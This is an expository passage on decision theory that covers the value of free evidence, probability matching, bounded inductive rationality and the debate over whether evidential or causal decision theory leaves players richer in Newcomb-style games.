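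Sure-loss measures also fail to detect inaccurate credences. Betty, with her credence of 0.9 that any coin will land heads, is perfectly coherent as long as her credence in tails is 0.1. She isn't vulnerable to a Dutch book, but she still loses money betting on heads. Konek makes the same point by comparing conspiracy theorists with superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction). Both groups may be perfectly coherent, but only the superforecasters' credences are a good guide to action.

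In the Dutch data, the stricter score added almost nothing to the ordinary score as a predictor of household wealth, even though it also counts choices that no attitude to risk could justify. The researchers suggest that it may just be a noisier measure of the same ability.

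## Games with a hidden fact or rule to discover

Betty gives every coin a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Being coherent doesn't help her, but watching some coins land might. In many games the hidden fact or rule is the same whoever is playing, and a player can learn about it by looking. These games should suit a rational player, since she can change her credences to fit what she sees and bet accordingly.

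### The value of looking first

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, with each equally likely, and you win 1 if you call the next toss correctly. Without more information, you win half the time, whatever you call. If you watch one toss first and it lands heads, your credence that the coin favours heads should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of another head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same goes for tails, so calling the side you saw wins 68 per cent of the time.

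In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician who defined type II rationality, proved a general version of this. You can either choose an act *a* now, or make a free observation with possible results *e* and then choose. The two options are worth

Choosing now: max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ *P*(*e*) × *EU*(*a* given *e*)

Looking first: Σ *P*(*e*) × max<sub>*a*</sub> *EU*(*a* given *e*)

Looking before you choose lets you pick the best act for each possible result, whereas choosing now commits you to one act for all of them. After looking, you can still pick the act you would have chosen blind, so looking first is never worth less than choosing now. It is worth more if some possible result would make another act better than your blind choice.

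| Free tosses before the bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 73.8% |
| Very many | almost 80% |

The second toss doesn't improve your chances of winning here. If it agrees with the first, you make the same bet as before, and if it disagrees, you are back to even odds.

Others reached this result before Good. Ramsey proved it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note written decades before it was published, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds another early version in a paper from 1931. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that leaves you unsure what you saw. If you glimpse the free toss in bad light and are only 90 per cent sure it was heads, betting on heads still wins 64 per cent of the time.

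### Expected results and actual ones

The theorem shows that looking is better on average by the player's own credences, but looking can still make her worse off in the game she is actually playing.

| | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads without looking | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Watch one toss and bet on the same side | 68% | 68% | 68% |

If the coin favours heads, a player who would otherwise have bet on heads lowers her chances from 80 to 68 per cent by looking at a free toss first, because one free toss in five lands tails and misleads her. Someone who knew the coin's bias would advise her not to look. For this reason, the preamble to Ramsey's note describes collecting evidence as gambling with one's expectation. A stubborn player who always bets on heads can therefore beat a rational one if the coin happens to favour heads. But if they both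 keep betting on that coin, the rational player soon works out its bias, and the stubborn player's lead stops growing.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the theorem's conclusion as a general claim because the proof assumes that looking is free and does not change anything the bets depend on. Evidential decision theory can also recommend not looking in some games where someone has predicted the player's choice.

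*Can free evidence be bad* shows that the theorem also doesn't hold for players whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers, under the plausible rules for choosing with such credences. Suppose you know that a coin is fair, but you have no idea whether it rained in Lima yesterday, so your credence in rain ranges from 0 to 1. A bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 on heads has an expected profit of 0.10. Before you bet, someone truthfully tells you that either the coin landed heads and it rained, or it landed tails and it didn't. Heads is now as likely as rain, so your credence in heads also ranges from 0 to 1. If you judge a bet by the worst probability in the range, you turn it down. You would also have turned it down if she had told you the opposite, so you could see in advance that her free report would make you reject a good bet.

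### A rule the player never considered

A more serious problem arises when the player gives the truth no credence. Suppose the tosses alternate between heads and tails, but she thinks the two coins are the only possibilities. If she watches one toss and bets that the next will land the same way, she always loses. Someone who ignores the free toss and guesses wins half the time. Good's theorem still holds, because by her own credences she expected to win 68 per cent of these bets.

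A longer record doesn't help her, even if she keeps count and bets on whichever side has come up more often. After an odd number of tosses, one side leads by one, and she bets on it and loses. After an even number, the sides are level, so she guesses. Overall, she wins a quarter of her bets. After 1,000 tosses she still has a credence of 0.5 in each coin, although either coin would be very unlikely to alternate so regularly. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a credence that starts at zero stays at zero.

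Giving a small initial credence to the hypothesis that the tosses alternate, starting with either side, is enough to fix this. If that credence is 0.01 and she splits the rest between the two coins, she loses two of her first three bets and then wins every time. If it is one in a million, she loses seven of her first thirteen bets and then wins every time.

Someone can consider every sequence possible and still never learn that the tosses alternate. Suppose she treats all sequences of a given length as equally likely. Of those that begin by alternating six times, half continue with heads and half with tails, so she still thinks heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, and this is true however long the alternation has lasted. To stop losing, she needs some starting credence in the true rule, or in one that predicts about as well, and that credence can't shrink towards zero for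 longer games.

### Predicting a random sequence

People are rarely as closed-minded about patterns as this bettor. They often make the opposite mistake and see patterns in random sequences, which may explain a well-known oddity in how they bet.

*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly predict whether a green or a red light will come on. If green comes on at random 70 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts green will be right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead predict green on about 70 per cent of trials and red on the rest, which makes them right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Psychologists call the first strategy maximising and the second probability matching.

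One view is that matching is just a mistake. In 2003 the psychologists Richard West and Keith Stanovich asked 445 students how they would predict 60 rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, if they could win $1 for each correct prediction. Always predicting red (maximising) would earn $40 on average, and predicting red twice as often as green (matching) would earn about $33. Matching was the most popular of the five strategies offered, chosen by 168 students, while 150 chose maximising. The maximisers reported an average score of 1,215 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, against 1,161 for the matchers.

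That gap is about half a standard deviation, so many matchers scored higher than many maximisers. But West and Stanovich found the same tendency among another 715 students, and again when students guessed cards one at a time. Koehler and James report that two later studies replicated this result. Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024) found that people who are better with numbers are more likely to maximise.

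Matching may still make sense if you don't know that the sequence is random. Someone who had worked out a pattern in which green appears 70 per cent of the time would predict green 70 per cent of the time, and be right every time. Someone still trying out possible patterns would predict green about as often, so in a random sequence they would appear to be matching.

In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) tested this idea by having people predict a random sequence and later adding a pattern to it. People who had matched during the random part were more likely to find the pattern. But some matchers weren't looking for one. They just repeated a prediction that had been right and switched after one that had been wrong. With two options, that means always predicting whatever happened last, which also makes 70 per cent of predictions green and 58 per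 cent correct. In one of the two experiments, the people who did this had lower working memory capacity.

*Maximizing as satisficing* (Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell, 2020) adapted the task for 81 individuals and 27 groups of three. Each individual or group made 576 predictions about whether a square would appear above or below a cross, and each person earned two cents for every correct prediction. In one half of the task, the square appeared at random, with a 67 per cent chance of one position. In the other half, a fixed sequence of 12 positions repeated 24 times. Nobody told the participants whether there was a pattern.

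In a task like this, searching for a pattern can easily be worthwhile. Someone who matches throughout the random half gets about 160 of its 288 predictions right, 32 fewer than the 192 a maximiser gets. The maximiser also gets 192 right in the patterned half. A searcher who matches until they find the pattern, and then makes no mistakes, beats the maximiser by about 32 in that half if they find it halfway through, after 12 repetitions. This makes up for the loss in the random half, and a searcher who finds the pattern sooner comes out ahead overall.

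But the results only weakly supported the claim that matchers are better at finding patterns. Matchers did slightly better than other participants, by a margin that could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.137). The people who did best on the pattern tended to have picked the likelier position between 70 and 90 per cent of the time in the random half, which is between matching and maximising. Even this curved relationship explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in pattern accuracy.

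The groups maximised as well as the best individuals when the sequence was random. But when there was a pattern, seven of the 27 groups were still picking the likelier position nearly every time at the end, so they got about two thirds right. Groups that talked more in their recorded discussions about how well maximising worked tended to do worse on the pattern. They seem to have used maximising as a way to avoid searching for the pattern.

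Other experiments show that pattern search doesn't fully explain matching. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009), Koehler and James found that people matched even when they couldn't find or use a pattern, and that many matchers rated maximising as better once they had read a description of it. In a later experiment, they set out ten pairs of cups, one green and one red, and hid a dollar coin under one cup in each pair. They chose the cup by rolling a die with seven green faces and three red. People knew this and placed all ten guesses before seeing any result. Many still guessed green seven times and red three times, and over 40 per cent of these matchers later said that guessing green every time was the better strategy.

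Koehler and James suspect that people picture the whole sequence, expect seven greens and three reds, and guess in the same proportion. When they replaced ten rounds of one game with ten different games that had the same odds, the share of people who matched exactly fell from 38 to 3 per cent. So some matchers may be giving up a few correct guesses for a chance to find a rule, but many seem to have missed a better strategy that they would accept if someone pointed it out.

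### When ignoring the data wins

The average return on an asset is a hidden fact that an investor can estimate only from past results. Suppose a share fund earns 0.5 per cent a month more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The investor's utility rises with her portfolio's average return and falls with its variance, so the ideal amount to put in the fund is proportional to the fund's average extra return. She knows the standard deviation, but she estimates the average from *T* months of independent returns and invests as if her estimate were exact.

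With *T* months of data, the investor's estimation errors lose her, on average, a fraction 100/*T* of the benefit of investing the ideal amount. With 100 months, she does no better than leaving all her money in savings. Someone who always invested half the ideal amount would lose a quarter of the benefit. The investor does better than that only with more than 400 months of data, or about 33 years.

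An investor with more assets has more average returns to estimate, and so more chances to get one wrong. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 ways of calculating an optimal portfolio with simply dividing the money equally among the assets. They used seven sets of market data, and judged each method by its returns in the period after the data used to calculate the portfolio. After adjusting for risk, they found that none of the 14 was consistently better than equal division. They calculated that the standard method would need around 3,000 months of data to beat equal division for a portfolio of 25 assets, and around 6,000 months for one of 50.

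Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied in *In Defense of Optimization* that the problem was estimating returns from short, recent samples. Their optimised portfolios beat equal division when they used longer samples, or rough but plausible assumptions about returns. Tu and Zhou (2011) found in *Markowitz Meets Talmud* that mixing equal division with an optimised portfolio did better than equal division alone in most cases.

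None of this contradicts Good's theorem. The investor who treats an estimate as exact is not maximising expected utility given her evidence, because she also has evidence that the estimate could be far off. If she allowed for that, a few years of good returns would change her plans only a little, and her portfolio might not differ much from one built by a simple rule.

### Choosing by track record

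Even a player with sensible credences may be unable to do the calculations the theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. As with the prime factors of 82,717, the theory requires her to know the digit, even if calculating it costs more than the prize.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that such a player could meet. She makes a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every round she can take either a guaranteed 0.6 or the value of a binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Each round uses a digit much further along than the last. If she can't predict these digits better than chance, they are worth 0.5 on average, so she should learn to take the 0.6.

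In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an action in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The player also gives her own estimate of the reward she will get. She is a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates are not higher on average than her actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than her estimate in infinitely many rounds, she keeps testing it by doing what it recommends, and its record on those tests falls without limit. The record is the total of the rewards she received minus the rewards it promised.

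Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6. The reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0, and she can't keep estimating less than 0.6 forever. Her estimates can't be too high on average either, so she has to earn at least 0.6 on average in the long run. If the digits are unpredictable, she can do that only by taking the 0.6 nearly every time. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9 would fall short by 0.4 per test on average, which gives her good reason to reject it.

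A computer program can meet both conditions by running an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The program follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from its account and adds the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money and loses its influence.

A hypothesis gets further chances because the program also gives every hypothesis a small allowance. In the paper's example, hypothesis number *i* gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. The first hypothesis on the list gets about 7 units over the first 1,000 rounds, and about 7 more over the next 999,000. So the program keeps testing a bad hypothesis, but less and less often.

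Oesterheld and colleagues prove several things about agents that consider every hypothesis they could compute within some time limit:

- If one option always pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can easily identify it and work out that amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run.
- If an option pays off at random with a known average, the agent will do at least as well as that average. This also holds for payoffs that only look random to an agent with limited computing power, as the digits of π seem to.
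- Two such agents playing each other can settle into any pattern of play that gives both of them more than they could guarantee on their own, including cooperation in games where other learning methods lead both players to defect.

The first result applies to the alternating tosses. One simple hypothesis recommends heads on odd-numbered tosses and tails on even ones, and predicts a reward of 1 each time. If the tosses follow that order, the prediction is always correct, so the agent's average reward approaches 1.

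As with a prior, though, this works only if the hypothesis is on the list, and no program can consider every hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit must itself take longer than that limit, though it need not take much longer. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

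These guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent can lose its first million bets and still meet both conditions. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program has to do well from the start, because its score counts every reward, but someone has to find that program first. The new theory also counts only the immediate reward of each choice. An agent could take a reward of 0.7 today that meant getting nothing from tomorrow on and still count as rational, even though taking 0.6 every day would give it more by the second day.

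## Newcomb's problem and whether poorer players can be more rational

In Newcomb's problem, someone has predicted the player's choice and set up the game to match. Players who choose differently therefore tend to face different setups, whereas the digits of π and the bias of a coin are the same for everyone who bets on them. Many philosophers think the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is the one that usually leaves people poorer. Philosophers have argued over this since Robert Nozick introduced them to the problem in 1969.

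You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday, a reliable predictor forecast your choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. You know all of this.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
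| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### How the two theories calculate

Evidential and causal decision theory both rank actions by expected utility, but they calculate it with different probabilities. If *k* is a state that the choice can't affect, such as the contents of the opaque box, the values of an action *a* are

Evidential: *V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*k* given *a*) × *u*(*a*, *k*)

Causal: *U*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*k*) × *u*(*a*, *k*)

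The two probabilities differ here because your choice is evidence about what the predictor did. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds of player, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The evidential values are

One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

Both boxes: 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

Taking only one box has the higher evidential value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

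For the causal calculation, let *q* be your credence that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

"I gain either way" is a bad argument when the choice affects the state. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give the example of an extortionist who will smash your windscreen unless you pay him $10. You would be $10 richer for not paying whether the windscreen ends up broken or intact, but you should pay, because paying keeps it intact. The causal decision theorist's case for taking both boxes relies on the prediction being unlike the windscreen, because it is already in the past and your choice can't change it. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that if declining the $1,000 had somehow caused the predictor to put the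 million in the box, causal decision theory would also favour taking one box.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, imagines two players who face the problem every month. Eva follows evidential decision theory and takes one box, while Casey follows causal decision theory and takes both. Each time, they think it is their only play, and afterwards they forget it. Eva usually makes $1,000,000 and Casey usually makes $1,000. Eva's side can then argue as follows:

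1. In Newcomb's problem, players who follow evidential decision theory are richer on average than players who follow causal decision theory.
2. The best explanation is that evidential decision theory gives rational advice here and causal decision theory doesn't.
3. Therefore, evidential decision theory gives rational advice here and causal decision theory doesn't.

A shorter version of the argument is that taking one box is rational because it has the highest expected return. Wells objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since the "expected return" of $900,000 is simply the evidential value. The longer version starts from a premise both sides accept, that Eva ends up richer.

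Causal decision theorists usually reply that Eva is richer because she was offered more. Wells traces this reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and Lewis and James Joyce endorsed it. Eva typically chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller sum. Casey typically chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the $1,000, which is the most anyone in her position could have got.

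Wells makes the point with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer looks at the player's eyes instead of predicting the choice, and puts the million in the opaque box if the eyes seem blue. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box each month and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue gets far richer, but his wealth is no evidence that he chose well. He gives up $1,000 every month for no reason, since taking it would not have changed the colour of his eyes.

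Wells brings Newcomb's problem closer to this case by supposing that the predictor scans the player's brain and puts in the million if the player has a neural feature common among people who take one box. Eva tends to have the feature and Casey tends to lack it, so the predictor rewards Eva for her brain much as the observer rewards Blue for his eyes.

The two games still differ in what the player knows. Blue knows his own eye colour, so taking one box gives him no new evidence about the money, and evidential decision theory also favours taking both. Eva doesn't know the result of her scan, and her choice is evidence about it. Someone who defends her choice can therefore accept that Blue is foolish without accepting that Eva is. But Bluecomb shows that one group can be richer than another without having chosen better.

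### When wealth is evidence of rationality

Wells accepts that wealth can be evidence of rationality. In his Coin Toss game, a box contains a cheque for $6,000 if a fair coin landed heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it landed tails. You can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. Buying it loses $2,000 a month on average, and taking it for free gains $1,000. The coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque, so players who take the box for free get richer because they choose better.

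Wells thinks we can infer rationality from wealth only when the players had an equal opportunity to succeed. Lewis had looked for a case in which players like Casey would end up rich, and had concluded that none existed. Wells set out to find a game in which a coin flip determines where the money goes, the two theories still disagree, and Casey does better.

He starts from the fact that evidential players sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose Eva must either look inside the opaque box before choosing or pay a fee not to. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Before looking, she values taking both boxes at only $101,000 if the predictor is 90 per cent reliable. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, which she values at $900,000. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

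Paying for this seems strange, but after a small fee Eva is still richer than Casey, because the predictor tends to put the million in her box. Wells therefore combines the two games, using the coin to distribute the money and the predictor only to control a light.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

The box again contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, depending on a fair coin toss. You can buy it for $3,000 or take it for free. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box and sets a light based on both the forecast and the contents.

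| | Predictor expects you to buy | Predictor expects you to take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | A second coin toss decides | Light on |
| Invoice in the box | Light off | A second coin toss decides |

You can look at the light for free before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose Eva looks, finds the light on, and believes that the predictor is never wrong. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and the table shows that the light can then be on only if the box contains the cheque. She is therefore certain to gain 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000 by buying. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that. Out of 100 players who take it for free, 50 have the cheque and all see the light on, while 50 have the invoice and about 25 see it on. Her credence that she has the cheque is then 50/75, or two thirds. The same reasoning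 gives the figures for when the light is off.

| | Evidential value of buying | Evidential value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 = 2,667 |
| Light off | 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000 = −3,667 | −4,000 |

Eva will buy the box whichever colour the light shows. Before looking, though, she would rather take it for free, because without the light her choice tells her nothing about the contents. At that stage, buying is worth −$2,000 to her and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She knows that if she looks, she will buy. If she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, she will take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average. That is better than losing $2,000, so she pays. By the same reasoning, she would pay any fee below $3,000. Good's theorem that free evidence is never worth avoiding therefore fails for her.

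The light makes no difference to what Casey does. Whatever is in the box, buying it leaves her $3,000 worse off than taking it for free. She knows she will take it for free after looking, so she has no reason to pay the fee.

| | First stage | Second stage | With the cheque | With the invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Pays $2,000 | Takes it for free | +$4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |
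| Casey | Looks at the light | Takes it for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

In Wells's game, the players make the same choices when the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect predictor. Each player gets the cheque half the time, so Eva can't attribute her poverty to what was in the box. Wells concludes that causal decision theory gives rational advice in this game and evidential decision theory doesn't.

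### Whether Eva and Casey face the same problem

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of evidential decision theory, replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has presented a decision problem in which evidential players do worse than causal players. He argues that the example gives rise to four possible problems, and that evidential players do at least as well in each. He also claims that in another game, causal players have the same opportunities as evidential players but end up poorer.

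Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the complaint that the comparison is between people in different positions. When Eva and Casey decide whether to pay the fee, Eva knows that she will later follow evidential decision theory, and Casey knows that she will follow causal decision theory. They therefore have different evidence about something that matters to the decision.

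Wells's numbers match Ahmed's description if you separate players by what they know when they choose. With a perfect predictor, there are four situations to compare.

| What the player knows | Evidential player | Causal player |
|---|---|---|
| The light is on | Buys: +$3,000 | Takes it for free: +$2,667 |
| The light is off | Buys: −$3,667 | Takes it for free: −$4,000 |
| She hasn't looked, and would buy if she did | Pays the fee: −$1,000 | Pays the fee: −$1,000 |
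| She hasn't looked, and would take it for free if she did | Looks: +$1,000 | Looks: +$1,000 |

A causal player who expected to buy the box after looking would pay to stop herself, just as Eva does. If the two players have the same expectations, they do equally well at the first stage. The evidential player does better at the second stage, whether the light is on or off.

Buyers can do better in both of these cases and still lose $3,000 more than the others overall, because only a quarter of buyers see the light on, compared with three quarters of those who take the box for free. This kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, leaves open which comparison to trust. Wells can say that nobody is paid for seeing the light on, and that the two groups have the cheque equally often.

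Weatherson thinks the complaint about different evidence would also undermine the original argument against Casey. In Newcomb's problem, Eva expects to take one box and so believes the opaque box is full, while Casey expects to take both and believes it is empty. If players with different beliefs can't be compared in Wells's game, they can't be compared in Newcomb's problem either. That seems right for players who already know which theory they follow. Eva's side could limit the comparison to players who have no view yet about what they will do, but Wells's game depends on players who foresee their own choices.

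### Binding yourself

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could commit in advance. She calculates that the plan "don't pay, then take the box for free" is worth +1,000, more than any other plan. In one version of the game, Wells lets each player write both decisions on a card, hand it to a proxy, and watch from a soundproof glass cell while the proxy carries them out. Eva then writes down the same decisions as Casey and does equally well on average.

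Wells accepts this but says that it is a different game. When Eva has to act for herself, she knows that she won't keep to the plan after seeing the light, so the plan isn't one of her options. Wells also rejects the defense that Eva is poor because she can't bind herself, and not because she follows a bad theory, since Casey can't bind herself either and still makes money. He would excuse a theory for doing badly without binding only if every other theory did equally badly, and causal decision theory does better here.

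But Eva's defenders can make the same reply about Newcomb's problem. Casey would be better off if she could commit to taking one box before the predictor made the forecast. Neither she nor Eva can do that, yet Eva makes a fortune. To explain why this doesn't count against Casey, Wells has to return to the claim that Eva was offered more, so the argument about binding depends on the argument about opportunity.

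### A baseball bet

Frank Arntzenius had already proposed a game in which causal players seem to get richer. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. You must bet on each game, risking either $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

If Eva learns she will win, the Red Sox bet wins her $2 and the Yankees bet only $1. If she learns she will lose, the Red Sox bet loses her $1 and the Yankees bet loses her $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and since they win only one game in ten, she loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's causal player treats the game's result as outside her control, bets on the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

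Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. The figures make the second objection easy to see. Those who choose the Red Sox earn more, both among bettors who have heard that they will win and among bettors who have heard that they will lose. They do worse overall only because they hear bad news much more often. This is the same reversal as with Wells's light.

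Wells agrees that the argument fails and tries to repair it by letting players pay to silence the predictor. Eva pays so that she will bet on the Yankees, but Casey pays too. If Casey learns that she will lose and is confident that she'll bet on the Yankees, she must be confident that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. By her calculation, betting on the Yankees is better only if her credence in a Yankees win is above two thirds, and planning to bet on them lowers that credence. She doesn't have this problem in Newcomb Coin Toss, because taking the box for free is $3,000 better than buying it whatever she believes.

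### A game that can favour either theory

Weatherson wanted a game in which the players know the same things when their choices diverge. You see how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. You say "up" or "down", and the demon guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted your strategy, meaning what you would say after heads and after tails. If your word gives no information, or contradicts the prediction, the demon guesses at random. Your payoffs are as follows.

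| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, you say "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, you say "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, you say "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, you say "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, the value of each word depends on what the demon predicted you would say.

| After tails | Demon predicted "up" | Demon predicted "down" |
|---|---|---|
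| You say "up" | 34 | 40 |
| You say "down" | 22 | 44 |

The evidential player compares the two cases in which the prediction is right. Saying "down" gives her 44 and saying "up" gives her 34, so she says "down". But a player who says "up" after heads and "down" after tails tells the demon how the coin landed. She gets 40 half the time and 44 the other half, an average of 42.

Neither word is better for every prediction the demon could have made, so versions of causal decision theory differ on this choice. In the version Weatherson uses, which comes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, the player adds up each row and chooses "up", since 74 is more than 66. If a player always says "up", the demon has to guess, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

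By Wells's standard of equal opportunity, however, this game isn't clearly fair, because the causal player now has the better offer. The demon has predicted different strategies for the two players, so after heads the evidential player can get only 40 by saying "up", while Gallow's player can expect 220.

Weatherson thinks arguments from wealth prove too much, because they can favour either theory, so he doesn't claim that the example refutes evidential decision theory. If the prize were cut from 400 to a positive amount below 60, the evidential player would have the higher average, but neither player would choose differently. Under both theories, "up" is the right choice after heads for any positive prize, and the prize can't affect the right choice after tails under either.

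### Paying to make bad news less informative

Eva pays the fee in Wells's game to prevent a later choice she disapproves of. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case where paying prevents nothing. The title refers to Lewis's charge that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning it favours acting to get good news instead of good results.

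John's captors have tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, they will torture him, and if it landed heads, they will let him go. Before they do either, he sees a light in each of two rounds. Each light is either red or green, and the probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red. The captors erase his memory after each round, so he can't tell which round he is in, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He is now looking at a red light.

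His credence that he will be tortured depends on how many red lights he can expect to see in each case. If he never pays, his credence is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9.

| | Red lights if tails | Red lights if heads | Credence in torture on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.900 |
| John always pays | 1.89 | 0.29 | 0.867 |

Paying makes false alarms more common, so each red light is weaker evidence of tails. If John minds torture enough, evidential decision theory favours paying a dollar to lower his credence in tails by about 0.033. But the coin has already landed, and the payment can't affect what happens to him. Causal decision theory therefore favours keeping the dollar.

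The calculation requires assumptions about how to form credences when you don't know what time it is, which is controversial. Isaacs and Levinstein deal with this by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in a random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. They say that all the major views then give these credences. For anyone who distrusts cases about memory loss, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

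People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they have less money. The "Why ain'cha rich?" objection now applies to the evidential player. She could reply that payers suffer less torture per red light, but that is only because they bring about extra red lights. Counting lights instead of people seems a poor way to measure how well someone is doing. Eva's side is harder to defend here than in Wells's game, where the dispute is about which people to compare.

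### An argument for both boxes that doesn't mention wealth

Spencer and Wells also favour taking both boxes, but they reject the usual reason for it, that you should never choose an option if another is better in every possible state and your choice can't affect which state you are in. In their counterexample, you press a white button or a black one and receive whatever is in the box of the same colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it predicted you wouldn't choose and nothing in the other. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. But the predictor is right about 90 per cent of right-handed presses and only 50 per cent of left-handed ones.

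Whichever box has the money, pressing a given button with your right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with your left, so causal decision theory never recommends using the left hand. But people who press with their left hand average 0.5 × $100 = $50, while those who press with their right average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15. Spencer and Wells point out that everyone chooses in a room containing exactly $105, so the right-hand pressers can't say they were offered less. They conclude that right-hand pressers are poorer because they choose irrationally.

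So comparing players with equal opportunities doesn't always favour causal decision theory. Among players with the money in the white box, right-handers do worse because nine in ten of them have pressed the black button. Ahmed says such games exist, although Spencer and Wells use this one to improve the case for taking both boxes rather than attack it.

Spencer and Wells base their own argument on the option that is in fact best, meaning the one with the best actual outcome. You usually can't tell which option that is, so rationality can't require you to choose it. In the Miners Problem, for example, you know that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone, but not which one. Spencer and Wells claim that rationality does require you to choose the option that is in fact best if you can know which it is, and would still know after deciding to take it.

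Newcomb's problem meets that condition. You know that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, and deciding to take both gives you no reason to doubt it. The button game doesn't meet it, because deciding to press white with your right hand gives you reason to think that the money is in the black box.

To resist this argument, Eva has to deny that the option that is in fact best is the one with the best actual outcome. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that she could instead judge options by the evidential value they would have if she knew everything that her choice gives no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, that excludes the contents of the opaque box, so taking one box still has the higher value. Spencer and Wells find the suggestion coherent but hard to believe. They imagine a game in which a similar predictor has left $100 in box A, nothing in box B and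 $40 in an envelope. On Ahmed's proposal, the envelope would be the best option in fact, even though box A contains more money. Their objection is strong if "best in fact" means best in hindsight. But Eva may not accept that the rational choice has to be the one that is best in hindsight when choosing that way predictably leaves people poorer.

### What counts as the same opportunity

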